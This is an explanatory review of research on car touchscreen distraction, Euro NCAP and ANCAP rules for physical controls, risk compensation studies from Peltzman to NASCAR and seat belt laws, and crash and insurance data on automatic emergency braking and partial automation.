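Several of the same researchers then tested button layouts in *A Framework for Adapting In-Car Touchscreen Interfaces to Driver Behaviors* (Hwang, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Twelve drivers, aged 39.5 on average, held a steady 30 mph in a simulator while a voice told them which of 16 buttons to press. The buttons were all on one page or split across two or four, and were bigger when there were fewer to a page. In half of the runs, the drivers also counted down from 100 in sevens.

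Big buttons helped only when the right one was on the first page. When drivers weren't counting, they found a first-page button 0.35 seconds faster in the four-page layout than in the single-page one, but each further page added about a second. Counting slowed them by 0.34 to 0.45 seconds on average, depending on the layout.

More pages and more load both made drivers switch their gaze between road and screen more often, but the share of time they spent looking away did not change significantly. The 2025 experiment had found shorter glances but no clear change in how often drivers switched. Both samples were small and the touchscreen tasks differed, so it's hard to say how drivers generally divide their gaze between the two.

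Hwang and colleagues took these results to a two-hour workshop with four experienced designers of car interfaces, and produced a framework for screens that adapt to the driver. Over weeks or months, the system can learn which functions a driver uses and propose a better layout, which the driver can preview and undo. During a drive, it can only change how things look, for instance by highlighting likely buttons, dimming others or holding back notifications when the driver seems overloaded. It must never move a button while the car is moving, because drivers remember where things are. The volume, home and back controls always stay in the same place.

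To choose a layout, the framework adds up the time each button takes to reach, weighted by how often the driver wants it:

expected time = sum over all buttons of (time to select the button × chance that the driver wants it)

Based on the experiment's timings, a driver who uses all 16 buttons equally takes an average of about 1.7 seconds per selection on a single page and 2.8 seconds across four pages. The four-page layout is faster only when the four buttons on its first page account for more than about 82% of presses.

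A faster layout should reduce the time a driver spends looking away during each task, as long as the share of task time spent looking away stays the same. But a driver who finds the screen easier to use may also use it more. In the accounting rule for net safety, the layout would then lower the hazard per use but raise exposure. A simulator experiment that sets the number of presses in advance can't measure that increase in exposure.

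### Timing real cars on an airfield

The Swedish car magazine Vi Bilägare has tested production cars on a closed airfield at 110 km/h. The magazine's *Physical buttons outperform touchscreens in new cars, test finds* (2022) covers eleven new cars and a 2005 Volvo V70 with buttons. Its *Touchscreens in cars are moving in the wrong direction* (2026) covers a repeat of the test with ten new cars and a 2016 Volvo V60.

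Drivers first had time to learn each car's controls. They then did four sets of tasks:

- switch on the heated seat, make the cabin two degrees warmer and start defrosting the windows
- switch on the radio and find a given station
- reset the trip meter
- dim the instrument lighting and turn off the centre screen

The testers timed each set from when the driver had both hands on the wheel, and used the total time to work out how far the car had travelled. The magazine's own English report does not name the worst car of 2026, but *Finally, an Objective Test to Determine How Distracting Car Touchscreens Are* (Edelstein, 2026) identifies it as the Mazda CX-60, just behind the Mercedes CLA at 1,116 metres.

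| | 2022 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 756 m | 813 m |
| Best new car | Dacia Sandero, about 410 m | Volvo XC60, 485 m |
| Worst new car | MG Marvel R, 1,372 m | Mazda CX-60, 1,137 m |
| Older car with buttons | 2005 Volvo V70, 306 m | 2016 Volvo V60, 863 m |

The average rose by 57 metres, or about two seconds of driving, but this is weak evidence of a trend because the magazine tested different cars each time. Removing the MG alone would change the 2022 average to about 695 metres, a bigger change than the rise between the two tests. But the 2026 Tesla Model Y took over 100 metres less than the 2022 Model 3, although almost all of the Model Y's controls are on the screen.

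The results for the older Volvos don't clearly favor buttons. The 2005 car did better than every touchscreen car in both years. The 2016 car also had plenty of buttons, but they were smaller and came with more functions and menus, and it needed 78% more distance than the touchscreen XC60. The number of functions and how many menu steps it takes to reach them seem to matter at least as much as whether the control is a button.

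The distances include stretches when drivers were looking at the road, so nobody drove 813 metres without glancing up. Vi Bilägare timed the tasks but not the glances. If its drivers split their attention as the simulator drivers did, they would have looked away for 13 to 15 of the 27 seconds in an average 2026 run. The testers also repeated any run in which the driver wandered from the lane or failed to hold a steady speed, so the results show how long the tasks take when the driving goes well and leave out the lapses that matter most for safety.

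### Voice control, locked functions and buttons

Carmakers can also try to make the screen itself less dangerous. Voice control is the most obvious way, since drivers don't need to look for a button, but a car that has it can still draw their eyes off the road. *Infotainment System Demand Rating* (2019), from the American motoring organisation AAA, covers a 2018 Mazda CX-5 whose drivers made calls, sent texts and tuned the radio by voice, touchscreen and other means. Their eyes were often off the road across all tasks, and AAA rated the overall demand "very high". The rating combines voice with touch, so it doesn't show how much the voice commands reduced looking away, and newer voice systems may do better.

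Vi Bilägare left voice control out of its 2022 test because the systems couldn't control every function and didn't always work as advertised. A failed command can send the driver back to the screen.

Speaking also takes attention, even with the eyes on the road. Shen and colleagues cite Caird and colleagues' review of experiments, which found that conversations on the phone or with a passenger slow drivers' reactions. In the simulator's number task, repeating a number aloud didn't significantly raise drivers' ratings of mental load, but having to remember earlier numbers did. A short command to a car is probably closer to repeating a number, while a long exchange to find a restaurant may be closer to the harder tasks.

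Another approach is to lock functions such as typing while the car is moving, so that drivers can't spend time on them. In their review of earlier work, Hwang and colleagues report that interfaces which moved common functions up the screen, or simplified or disabled others, reduced distraction by cutting the number of interactions. Because that conclusion combines several designs, we can't tell from it how much a lock alone reduces time with eyes off the road. A proper test would also have to track phone use, since a driver who can't type an address on the dashboard may type it on a phone instead. A researcher who counted only glances at the dashboard would mistake that switch for a reduction in distraction.

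All About Industries' *Comeback of the buttons* describes a better comparison for physical buttons than the two old Volvos. The German inspection company Dekra tested a 2012 car against a 2022 car of the same type, and people operated many functions significantly faster in the older one. Dekra attributed this partly to the number of functions in the newer car and partly to the lack of anything to feel on a touchscreen. The test again measured operating time, so the effect on glances is still a guess, but the simulator results make it plausible. Drivers in the simulator often reached for the screen before looking at it, then had to look because they couldn't finish the movement by touch, as they could have with a button.

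### How drivers adapt to attention reminders

Reminders to watch the road are meant to interrupt a distraction without removing its source. The best evidence on how drivers adapt to them concerns partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching the road. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) followed 14 people who had never used such a system as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, conducted the study jointly with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If a driver ignores Autopilot's reminders, the warnings escalate until the car slows down and locks the driver out of the system.

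Malay Mail (2024) reported that the drivers covered more than 19,300 km with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 warnings, about one every 5 km. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, and this mostly kept the warnings from escalating. According to Electronics360, about half of the warnings came when the driver had one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. So some of the warnings may have gone to people who were paying attention, and a distracted driver could move the wheel enough without looking up.

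Over the month the drivers responded faster and fewer warnings escalated in the second half, but the share of time that drivers were disengaged around the alerts went up. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* explains that many drivers had learned the timing of the reminders, and some used this to carry on with distracting activities, pausing just long enough to stop each alert. An engineer who had only the car's warning log would not see this and might conclude that the reminders were teaching people to pay attention.

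This differs slightly from risk compensation because the drivers had learned how long they could go before a reminder, which doesn't require them to feel any safer. An offset also can't be calculated, because no group drove the same car without reminders, and distraction might have grown even more without them. In a companion study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, IIHS and the AgeLab found that some drivers multitasked more as they got used to the system, while others were more distracted with it from the start.

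A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to fool than a sensor that checks for movement of the steering wheel. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their safety ratings, now awards points for eye-tracking systems. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) defines a long distraction as a single look away lasting three to four seconds, and a short distraction as repeated looks away that total 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The car must warn the driver as soon as it detects either.

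The drivers in the 2025 simulator experiment would mostly have stayed within the limit for a single glance, since their glances averaged 1.2 seconds or less. But they looked away for about 15 seconds or more out of every 30, which would have exceeded the cumulative limit. A system that checked only for long glances would miss most touchscreen use.

Euro NCAP also gives points to cars whose collision warning or automatic brakes act at least 0.2 seconds earlier for a distracted driver than for an attentive one. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3 metres in that time, and about 17 metres during an average glance from the simulator experiment. The two distances aren't directly comparable, because automatic brakes can act while the driver is still looking away, but an earlier warning can offset only a small part of a long glance.

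### Rules that reward physical controls

Reminders and earlier braking compensate for a distracting control, but a physical control can remove the hazard, at least for that function, because the driver no longer has to search a screen. Euro NCAP began to reward physical controls in 2026. In its announcement, it cited consumer feedback as its reason for thinking buttons can reduce distraction.

A physical control has to move when pressed, and drivers must be able to find it by feel with little or no looking. Euro NCAP may accept one that doesn't move if it meets the other requirements and works for every driver, including those with cold fingers or gloves. The protocol of July 2026 sorts functions by the kind of control they need in order to score:

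| Accepted control | Functions |
|---|---|
| Physical only | Indicators, gear selector, hazard lights, emergency call, horn, manual wipers and washers, full beam, setting the speed of cruise control or the speed limiter and switching between them |
| Physical, or a touch control that is always available | Front demister, door mirrors, fog lights, turning driver assistance on or off and setting its following distance, volume, mute, skipping tracks or stations, answering or rejecting calls, temperature, fan speed, air vents, windows, door locks, seat position, interior lights |
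| Physical, touch, or a menu of at most two steps | Dipped headlights, headlight height, rear demister, automatic wiper settings, switching from radio to media, air recirculation, turning off the climate system, seat heating and cooling, steering wheel heating |
| Voice, with another way to do the same thing | Calling a contact, tuning to a chosen station, playing chosen music, entering a destination |
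| Physical, touch or voice | Ending navigation |

The short list of functions that need a physical control includes none of the tasks in Vi Bilägare's test. A carmaker can put the temperature and defroster controls on a touchscreen, and the seat heating in a menu, and still get full marks. Touch controls must generally be at least 10 mm square with 4 mm between them. The largest circles in the 2025 simulator experiment were about that size, and Shen and colleagues found that larger targets alone did not significantly improve performance.

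Euro NCAP's *Driver Controls Test Procedure* (2025) requires the laboratory to test the car in its factory settings and ignore programmable buttons, so carmakers can't meet the rules with shortcuts that owners set up themselves.

Euro NCAP gives carmakers little incentive to bring back physical buttons. Controls are worth 5 points, including one for the group with the indicators, gear selector and horn, while driver monitoring is worth 25. Autocar India's *Euro NCAP to penalise cars without essential physical buttons from 2026* puts these in a Safe Driving category of 100 points and reports that a car needs only 60% of them for five stars in 2026. A car can therefore lose all 5 points for its controls and still get the top rating. A carmaker that wants more points can gain many more from a camera that watches the driver than from bringing back the buttons.

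Australia and New Zealand have a looser version. ANCAP, which rates new cars there, developed its 2026–2028 rules with Euro NCAP. In a statement quoted in CarExpert's *New ANCAP safety assessment will target annoying tech*, it asks for physical buttons for important controls such as the horn, indicators, hazard lights, windscreen wipers and headlights, but carmakers can instead set aside a fixed part of the central screen for them. A driver who needs the wipers then avoids the extra second that each page added in the 2026 simulator experiment, but still has to find the control on a flat screen.

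## Studies of whether protected drivers take more risk

Driving simulators are a poor way to test whether people drive less carefully when they feel protected, because nobody can get hurt in them. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that without physical and financial risk, drivers don't face the trade-off between safety and speed that they make on real roads. Most of the evidence on risk compensation therefore comes from traffic and racetracks.

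### Peltzman's comparison

In the mid-1960s the US government began to require safety equipment in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Sam Peltzman's 1975 paper, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, reports that engineering studies implied annual road deaths would be 20% higher without this equipment. The rules should therefore have cut deaths by about a sixth.

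To check this, Peltzman had to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes his method. He used American accident data from 1947 to 1972 to relate the death rate before regulation to alcohol, youth, speed, income, the cost of an accident and a time trend. He then projected that relationship into the years after regulation, and separately compared places.

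If the equipment had worked as the engineers expected, deaths would have been about 17% below the projection. Peltzman found no such gap and concluded that the offset was "virtually complete". The figures over time suggested that the rules had saved some car occupants but that pedestrian deaths and nonfatal accidents had increased, as the theory of risk compensation predicts. Peltzman was most confident about total deaths, writing that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

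That conclusion depends heavily on the projection. An error of 2.5% a year in Peltzman's trend would grow to 19% over seven years, as large as the whole benefit the engineers predicted.

### The reanalyses

Critics first challenged the projection. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed the equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. Some variables were correlated with each other, the equations omitted important factors, and the comparison across places gave different results from the comparison over time.

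In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Leon Robertson objected to how Peltzman had grouped the deaths. If more people take up motorcycling, for example, more people will die outside cars even if car drivers behave as before. When Robertson accounted for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and dropped some of Peltzman's indirect measures, the model showed that regulation had reduced deaths, while pedestrian deaths had not changed.

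The best-known reanalysis is Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984). According to Vrolix, they extended the data to 1981 and added average car weight, the share of truck traffic, and the shares of driving on rural roads and on limited-access highways. They also estimated deaths inside and outside cars separately. They found some offset among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too little to cancel the fall in occupant deaths.

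Two more studies contradicted Peltzman. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, showed that reasonable changes to the model changed the result, and estimated that the standards saved tens of thousands of lives in the 1970s. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

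None of these studies measures the offset precisely. Crandall and Graham had only 35 years of national data, which is little for separating the effects of about eleven variables. But the full offset appears only in Peltzman's version, and Peltzman no longer defends the details. In his interview with Chicago Booth, he called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said that critics accept the basic theory but still disagree about the size of the response.

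### The Munich taxi trial

A trial in Munich in the 1980s was a better test because it assigned cars with anti-lock brakes to some drivers at random. These brakes stop the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. Evans, in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, cites a prediction that fitting them to every car in Germany would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

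Aschenbrenner and Biehl's *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a study in which researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes. According to Vrolix, the cabs were of the same make and otherwise identical. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They were testing risk homeostasis and expected no reduction in accidents, because anti-lock brakes do not change the level of risk that people are willing to accept.

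Cab drivers with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also drove faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately, braked extremely hard more often and got into more situations where someone had to react quickly to avoid a collision. When the researchers analysed another year of the company's accidents, they again found no difference in number or severity, although the cabs with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

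The trial avoids several problems of the national studies. The drivers faced real danger, they didn't choose their brakes, and the researchers observed the riskier driving directly instead of inferring it from deaths. But the trial is weak evidence that the offset was exactly 100%, because a 10% reduction in accidents is easy to miss. With two equal groups of cabs, each group would need to have at least about 800 accidents before a reduction that small could be distinguished from chance.

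The number of crashes also doesn't measure the harm they do. According to Evans, some types of crash became rarer and others more common, and the added crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented. Evans therefore concludes that the brakes reduced harm, but by less than expected.

### Anti-lock brakes in ordinary cars

As anti-lock brakes spread to private cars, researchers could study far more crashes. Vrolix reviews several of the resulting studies, and most found benefits in one kind of crash and harms in another.

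Evans and Gerrish compared two-car collisions in five American states. On wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The net change was 3%, well within the margin of error. Shorter stopping distances could explain the hits from behind without any riskier driving, because they leave less room for a following car with ordinary brakes. Compensation better explains the result on dry roads, where cars with anti-lock brakes were 23% more likely to hit a moving car ahead. Evans and Gerrish suspected that the drivers of these cars were following more closely or going faster.

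Cars with antilock brakes had more single-car crashes. Kahane found 29% more fatal ones on dry roads, which cancelled the gains from fewer collisions between cars. Hertz and colleagues found 24% more rollovers and 60% more fatal rollovers. A later study that also covered cars with optional antilock brakes found only the increase in rollovers, which still cancelled most of the benefit. In Australia, Delaney and Newstead found fewer collisions with other vehicles, 36% more crashes in which the car left the road, and no net change.

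Farmer and colleagues studied General Motors models that switched from no anti-lock brakes to standard ones. Fewer pedestrians, cyclists and occupants of other vehicles died in crashes with the cars that had the brakes, but crashes that killed someone inside those cars rose by 24%. This is the reverse of Peltzman's pattern, in which occupants become safer while people outside the car face more danger. A driver who can still steer during an emergency stop may swerve around a pedestrian and off the road, without having taken any extra risk beforehand. Risk compensation may therefore account for only part of the missing benefit in these studies.

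The clearest sign of compensation outside Munich comes from Norwegian taxis. In *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), researchers filmed taxis driving between Oslo and its airport. According to Vrolix, taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car ahead by 2.2 seconds on average and those without by 2.8 seconds, a difference of 15 metres at 90 km/h. The researchers apparently didn't assign the cars at random, so differences between the drivers may explain part of the gap.

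### More crashes and fewer injuries in stock-car racing

Sobel and Nesbit studied drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing organisation, in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007). Sobel said in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that they chose NASCAR because they could watch how the same drivers responded to safer cars on the same tracks and in the same weather. Their data covered 1972 to 1993, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015).

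As the cars got safer, the drivers had more accidents, but total injuries fell because the extra accidents offset only part of the protection.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a single rule, which required drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. They too found more accidents on the track. According to the passage Econlib quotes, serious injuries to drivers almost stopped. But spectators and pit crews, who don't wear the restraint, faced more risk. This is much closer to Peltzman's pattern than the anti-lock brake results are.

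A later study by Andrew Maness of 662 NASCAR races between 1994 and 2013 found that recklessness rose by as much as 3.8% when driver safety improved by 10%, according to the economics blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014). If the 10% means that a driver is 10% less likely to be injured in each crash, and crashes rise in proportion to recklessness, then a 3.8% rise in recklessness would mean injuries fall by 6.6% instead of 10% (0.9 × 1.038 ≈ 0.934). At this upper end of Maness's estimate, the added recklessness would offset about a third of the reduction in injuries.

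Drivers clearly became safer over this period. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* reported that crashes had become more common in the five years after Dale Earnhardt's death, but that none of the roughly 3,000 crashes had killed anyone in competition. Cushioned walls and better seats were also introduced in those years, so the restraint doesn't account for all of the improvement.

### Seat belt laws and people outside the car

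Deaths outside the car are a good test of whether drivers compensate for seat belts by taking more risk. Belts can't protect pedestrians, so if they change the number of pedestrians killed, they must do it by changing how people drive.

Some early studies suggested that seat belt laws put pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk. After Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, Harvey and Durbin found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. They cautioned against attributing all of these increases to the law. Evans and Graham found similar increases in American states where police could fine someone for not wearing a belt only after stopping the car for another offence. Deaths among car occupants in those states fell by about 8%.

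In 2003, Cohen and Einav published a more careful test, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. They had figures on actual belt use in all American states from 1983 to 1997, when almost every state passed a belt law. In a simple comparison, higher belt use went with more deaths both inside and outside cars, possibly because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. To avoid this bias, they compared each state with itself over time and used only the changes in belt use that came from the laws.

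Belts then clearly saved occupants, and the effect on everyone else was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates are in the form of percentages:

- a 1% rise in belt use cuts occupant deaths by about 0.13%
- a 1% rise in belt use changes other deaths by −0.04%, with a 95% range from about −0.28% to +0.20%

About 35,000 occupants and 5,000 people outside cars died each year. A 1% rise in belt use would save about 47 occupants and, at the worst end of the range, lead to about 10 more deaths outside cars. So the data can't rule out some compensation, but even then the extra deaths would be about a fifth of the lives saved.

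In one version of the analysis, however, deaths among people outside cars were about 9% higher under laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. The increase disappeared in another version, and belt use didn't explain it. Cohen and Einav doubt that it came from drivers taking more risk, but they have no other explanation.

Cohen and Einav's study also shows how a shortfall in lives saved can look like an offset. They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government expected 5,536. They attribute the gap to the government's calculation, which inferred belt use from drivers in fatal crashes instead of roadside observation. If riskier driving were the explanation, it would have to offset 46 to 73% of the expected savings.

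Experiments on seat belt wearers have had mixed results. In a Dutch study that Vrolix describes, people who didn't normally wear belts drove faster on a freeway when they had to wear one. Evans cites a test-track study that found no systematic change in speed. Weighing all the evidence available in 1991, he estimated that the offset for belts was between −20% and 10%, where a negative offset means people drive more carefully.

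### Who buys the safer car

Belt laws apply to everyone, but people choose their cars, and careful drivers may choose differently from reckless ones. This difference can hide risk compensation. In an invented example, careful drivers have 4 crashes per 1,000 drivers a year and other drivers have 8. Only the careful drivers buy cars with a new kind of airbag, and their rate rises to 5 because they become slightly less careful. A researcher who compares the two groups afterward finds rates of 5 and 8 and concludes that airbags are associated with safer driving, even though the buyers crash 25% more often than before.

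A safety feature can also look less effective than it is if riskier drivers are more likely to buy it. Evans mentions German insurance data in which cars with anti-lock brakes had more crashes, possibly for this reason. The extra crashes would then look like compensation even if nobody had changed their driving.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, tried to separate the effects of airbags and anti-lock brakes from differences between the drivers who get them, using data on 1,307 drivers in Washington State. They found that cautious drivers were more likely to get these features, but that neither feature significantly changed collisions or injuries. They took this to mean that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

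The data don't support such a firm conclusion. The best estimate was that airbags cut the chance of an injury accident by 20%, but the 95% range ran from a fall of about 69% to a rise of about 29%. Only 16 accidents in the original sample involved an evident injury or worse. The paper gives the engineers' predicted reduction in injuries as 20% in one place and as much as 40% in another. The best estimate implies no offset if the prediction was 20%, and an offset of half if it was 40%.

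Hoy, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *New Safety Technologies and Vehicle Safety*, used about 2.4 million insurance records from Taiwan for 2011 and 2012 to count claims for deaths and injuries to third parties. Cars with airbags front and back had fewer claims, as did cars with the most advanced braking systems. Airbags can't protect people in other vehicles, so the airbag result suggests that careful people had bought the cars with both sets of airbags.

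To control for differences between buyers of different cars, Hoy and colleagues followed 17,002 people who changed cars between the two years. People who got better airbags showed no statistically significant increase in the injuries they caused, though strong compensation should have produced one. People who moved to a car with fewer airbags were less likely to go from no claim to a claim, which fits compensation. Better brakes were associated with a fall in claims, so any compensation offset only part of their benefit.

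The method is better than comparing different owners, but it can leave small samples. Only about 5.5% of the switchers, or 935 people, moved to fewer airbags, and at the full sample's 1% claim rate they would make about nine claims a year. People also change cars when their lives change, and a new baby could affect both which car they choose and how they drive.

### Hedlund's four conditions

Hedlund proposed four conditions to explain why people compensate in some cases and not in others. As Vrolix summarises them, people won't compensate for a safety measure if they don't notice it, if it doesn't affect them, if they have no motive to change their behaviour, or if they aren't free to change it. A measure can affect drivers by changing how the car handles or by making them feel safer.

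The conditions fit most of the cases here reasonably well:

| Measure | Noticed? | Affects the driver? | Motive? | Free to respond? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beams hidden in car doors | Rarely | No | Weak | Partly | Probably none |
| Seat belts | Yes | A little | Weak | Partly | Little or none |
| Anti-lock brakes in taxis | Yes | Yes, in hard braking | Faster trips | Partly | Faster or closer driving |
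| Head restraints in racing | Yes | Yes | Winning | Largely | More crashes |

A Canadian experiment supports the first condition more directly. Its 81 participants tried different brakes on a test course. Those who had seen what anti-lock brakes could do drove faster around a curve and accelerated harder than those who had not.

Other researchers have proposed a simpler rule, that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for ones that reduce injuries. Drivers notice improved brakes every time they stop hard, but they don't experience what an airbag does until they crash. The Oslo study found that drivers compensated more for brakes than for airbags. The racing restraint is an exception, since it only reduces injuries and drivers still compensated for it. Hedlund's conditions explain that case better, because racing drivers know exactly what the restraint does and have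 a lot to gain from speed.

Such a table is easy to fill in once the results are known, and the conditions can't be used to predict how large the response will be. They can still help predict whether drivers will respond to a new product. Automatic emergency braking rarely activates, so many drivers will hardly notice it and probably won't change their driving much. But a driver who knows about it and wants to read a message on a large screen meets all four conditions.

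### How large the offset is

Estimates of how much of a safety gain drivers use up by taking more risk vary between studies. Evans describes an experiment that measured this unusually directly, though it tested extra power rather than a safety device. Drivers waited at a junction on a closed road and pulled out in front of an oncoming car. More acceleration would have given them an extra half second of safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up 74% of it.

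| Change | Offset |
|---|---|
| US equipment rules of the 1960s | About 100% according to Peltzman, much less in the reanalyses |
| Seat belts | Close to zero |
| Anti-lock brakes | Up to about 100% of the expected fall in crashes, but less of the fall in harm |
| Better protection for racing drivers | Up to about a third |
| Faster acceleration | 74% of the extra margin |

Few, if any, studies besides Peltzman's original one find a full offset in total harm. For equipment that only protects people in a crash, the better studies of ordinary drivers find an offset near zero, though they are uncertain enough that a modest one is possible. Offsets are larger when drivers can feel a feature improving the car's performance. Most of an expected reduction in crashes can disappear, as it did with anti-lock brakes. Automatic emergency braking also prevents crashes, but most drivers seldom feel it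 working, so its offset is probably well below 100%. None of these studies measured that offset.

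## Crash and insurance records of cars sold with both kinds of feature

Crash records show how much benefit a safety feature provides after drivers have responded to it. If automatic braking makes people less careful, police reports and insurance claims already include the resulting crashes. The records therefore come closer to measuring net safety than a simulator can. But they can't show how much of the benefit was lost to changes in driving, because they don't show how many crashes the brakes would have prevented if nobody had driven differently.

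### Automatic braking and rear-end collisions

The largest study of AEB comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data with the US road safety agency NHTSA. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than cars without it (95% range 48 to 50%). The reduction grew from 46% in 2015–2017 models to 52% in 2021–2023 models.

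The researchers didn't know how far each car had driven. As a substitute for mileage they used the number of times cars were hit from behind, because a car's own automatic brakes should make little difference to that. They then calculated

ratio = (striking ÷ struck, for cars with AEB) / (striking ÷ struck, for cars without AEB)

where "striking" counts the crashes in which a car hit the one ahead, and "struck" those in which another car hit it from behind. Cars with AEB had 115,248 striking crashes and 364,432 struck ones. Cars without it had 467,649 and 618,350. The ratio is 0.42, which would mean 58% fewer striking crashes. After the researchers adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the model year and other differences, the reduction was 49%.

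The method would fail if automatic emergency braking made cars more likely to be hit from behind, as anti-lock brakes apparently did. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) checks this using odometer readings from 8.6 million vehicles. Per mile driven, cars with automatic emergency braking hit other vehicles 50% less often than cars without it. They were also hit from behind about 6% less often, though a more cautious calculation couldn't distinguish this from no change. So the feature doesn't seem to make cars more likely to be hit from behind.

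Both results are rates, so they leave out any crashes that come from extra driving.

Automatic braking is at least as effective against injuries. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) reports a 55.3% reduction in front-to-rear crashes that caused a moderate or worse injury. CollisionWeek's *GM UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports that the University of Michigan and General Motors found 57% fewer injury crashes for GM cars with automatic braking and 14% fewer for those with lane keeping.

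The results for people outside the car are much weaker. AEB that detects pedestrians reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9%, with a 95% range of 3 to 14%. The raw counts showed a 26% reduction, but most of that came from other differences between the cars, their drivers and where they drove. According to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims*, an earlier IIHS study found that the technology reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% but worked less well at night.

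If a distracting screen raised every kind of crash by 10%, a car with both the screen and AEB would still have 44% fewer front-to-rear crashes than a car with neither, but pedestrians would lose the whole benefit of AEB. Any larger increase would break the European expert group's rule that no category of road user should face more risk, though it would take a much larger one to raise the total number of crashes.

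A new capability can also make a safeguard less effective. PARTS found that automatic emergency braking prevented about 4% fewer crashes for every extra 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight. Larger bodies and batteries add weight, but PARTS could not separate the effect of weight from that of vehicle type.

Carmakers have an interest in these results. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, the US Department of Transportation pays for the work and the non-profit MITRE analyses the data, but the partnership (PARTS) runs an analysis only if every participant agrees. That rule could prevent some awkward analyses, though PARTS did publish the poor result for pedestrians.

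### Mazda's bundles

Insurance claims cover many minor crashes that never reach the police. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the insurance-data arm of IIHS, compared claims for Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023 with six different safety packages. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) gives these results for the smallest and the largest:

| Package | Claims for damage to other people's property | Claims for injuries to other people |
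|---|---|---|
| Front AEB only | 13% fewer | 9% fewer |
| Front AEB with pedestrian detection, rear AEB, adaptive cruise control, high-beam assist, lane warning and lane departure prevention, attention alert | 39% fewer | 21% fewer (not statistically significant) |

The added features account for only part of the difference, because Mazda offered the larger packages on newer cars, which also had better versions of front automatic emergency braking (AEB). Much of the drop in claims came from rear AEB, which prevents the parking-lot bumps that make up most insurance claims. The 39% fall in property claims is therefore a poor guide to how many serious injuries the package prevents.

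Adding the attention alert brought no further reduction, even though it is the safeguard in the package aimed most directly at distraction, the hazard that a screen adds. IIHS suggests that the alert may rarely operate, because it activates only after about 20 minutes of driving at 41 to 86 mph and may not work without clear lane markings. So if Mazda's package makes up for a distracting screen, it does so mainly by braking when the driver isn't looking, rather than by getting the driver to look up.

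### Partial automation with and without the capability

Partial automation is one of the few capabilities whose safeguard is also sold without it. Carmakers usually include automatic emergency braking (AEB) with partial automation, but they have also sold many of the same models with AEB alone. Researchers can therefore compare cars that have both features with cars that have only the safeguard, which they can't do for Toyota's 4Runner.

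IIHS (2024) describes an HLDI study of insurance claims for the 2017–2019 Nissan Rogue, which found 8% fewer property damage claims with AEB and a collision warning. Neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, reduced claims further. In 2013–2017 BMWs and Minis, AEB and the warning were associated with 13% fewer property damage claims, or 25% fewer when the cars also had adaptive cruise control. BMW's partial automation brought no further significant reduction.

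Drivers are supposed to use partial automation on fast roads, and most insurance claims come from slow ones, so a real benefit could have disappeared in the average. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore turned to police reports from 17 states and counted only the crashes that partial automation might prevent. For the Rogue she found:

| Equipment | Front-to-rear crash rate, compared with no crash avoidance features |
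|---|---|
| Collision warning and AEB | 49% lower |
| The same with adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
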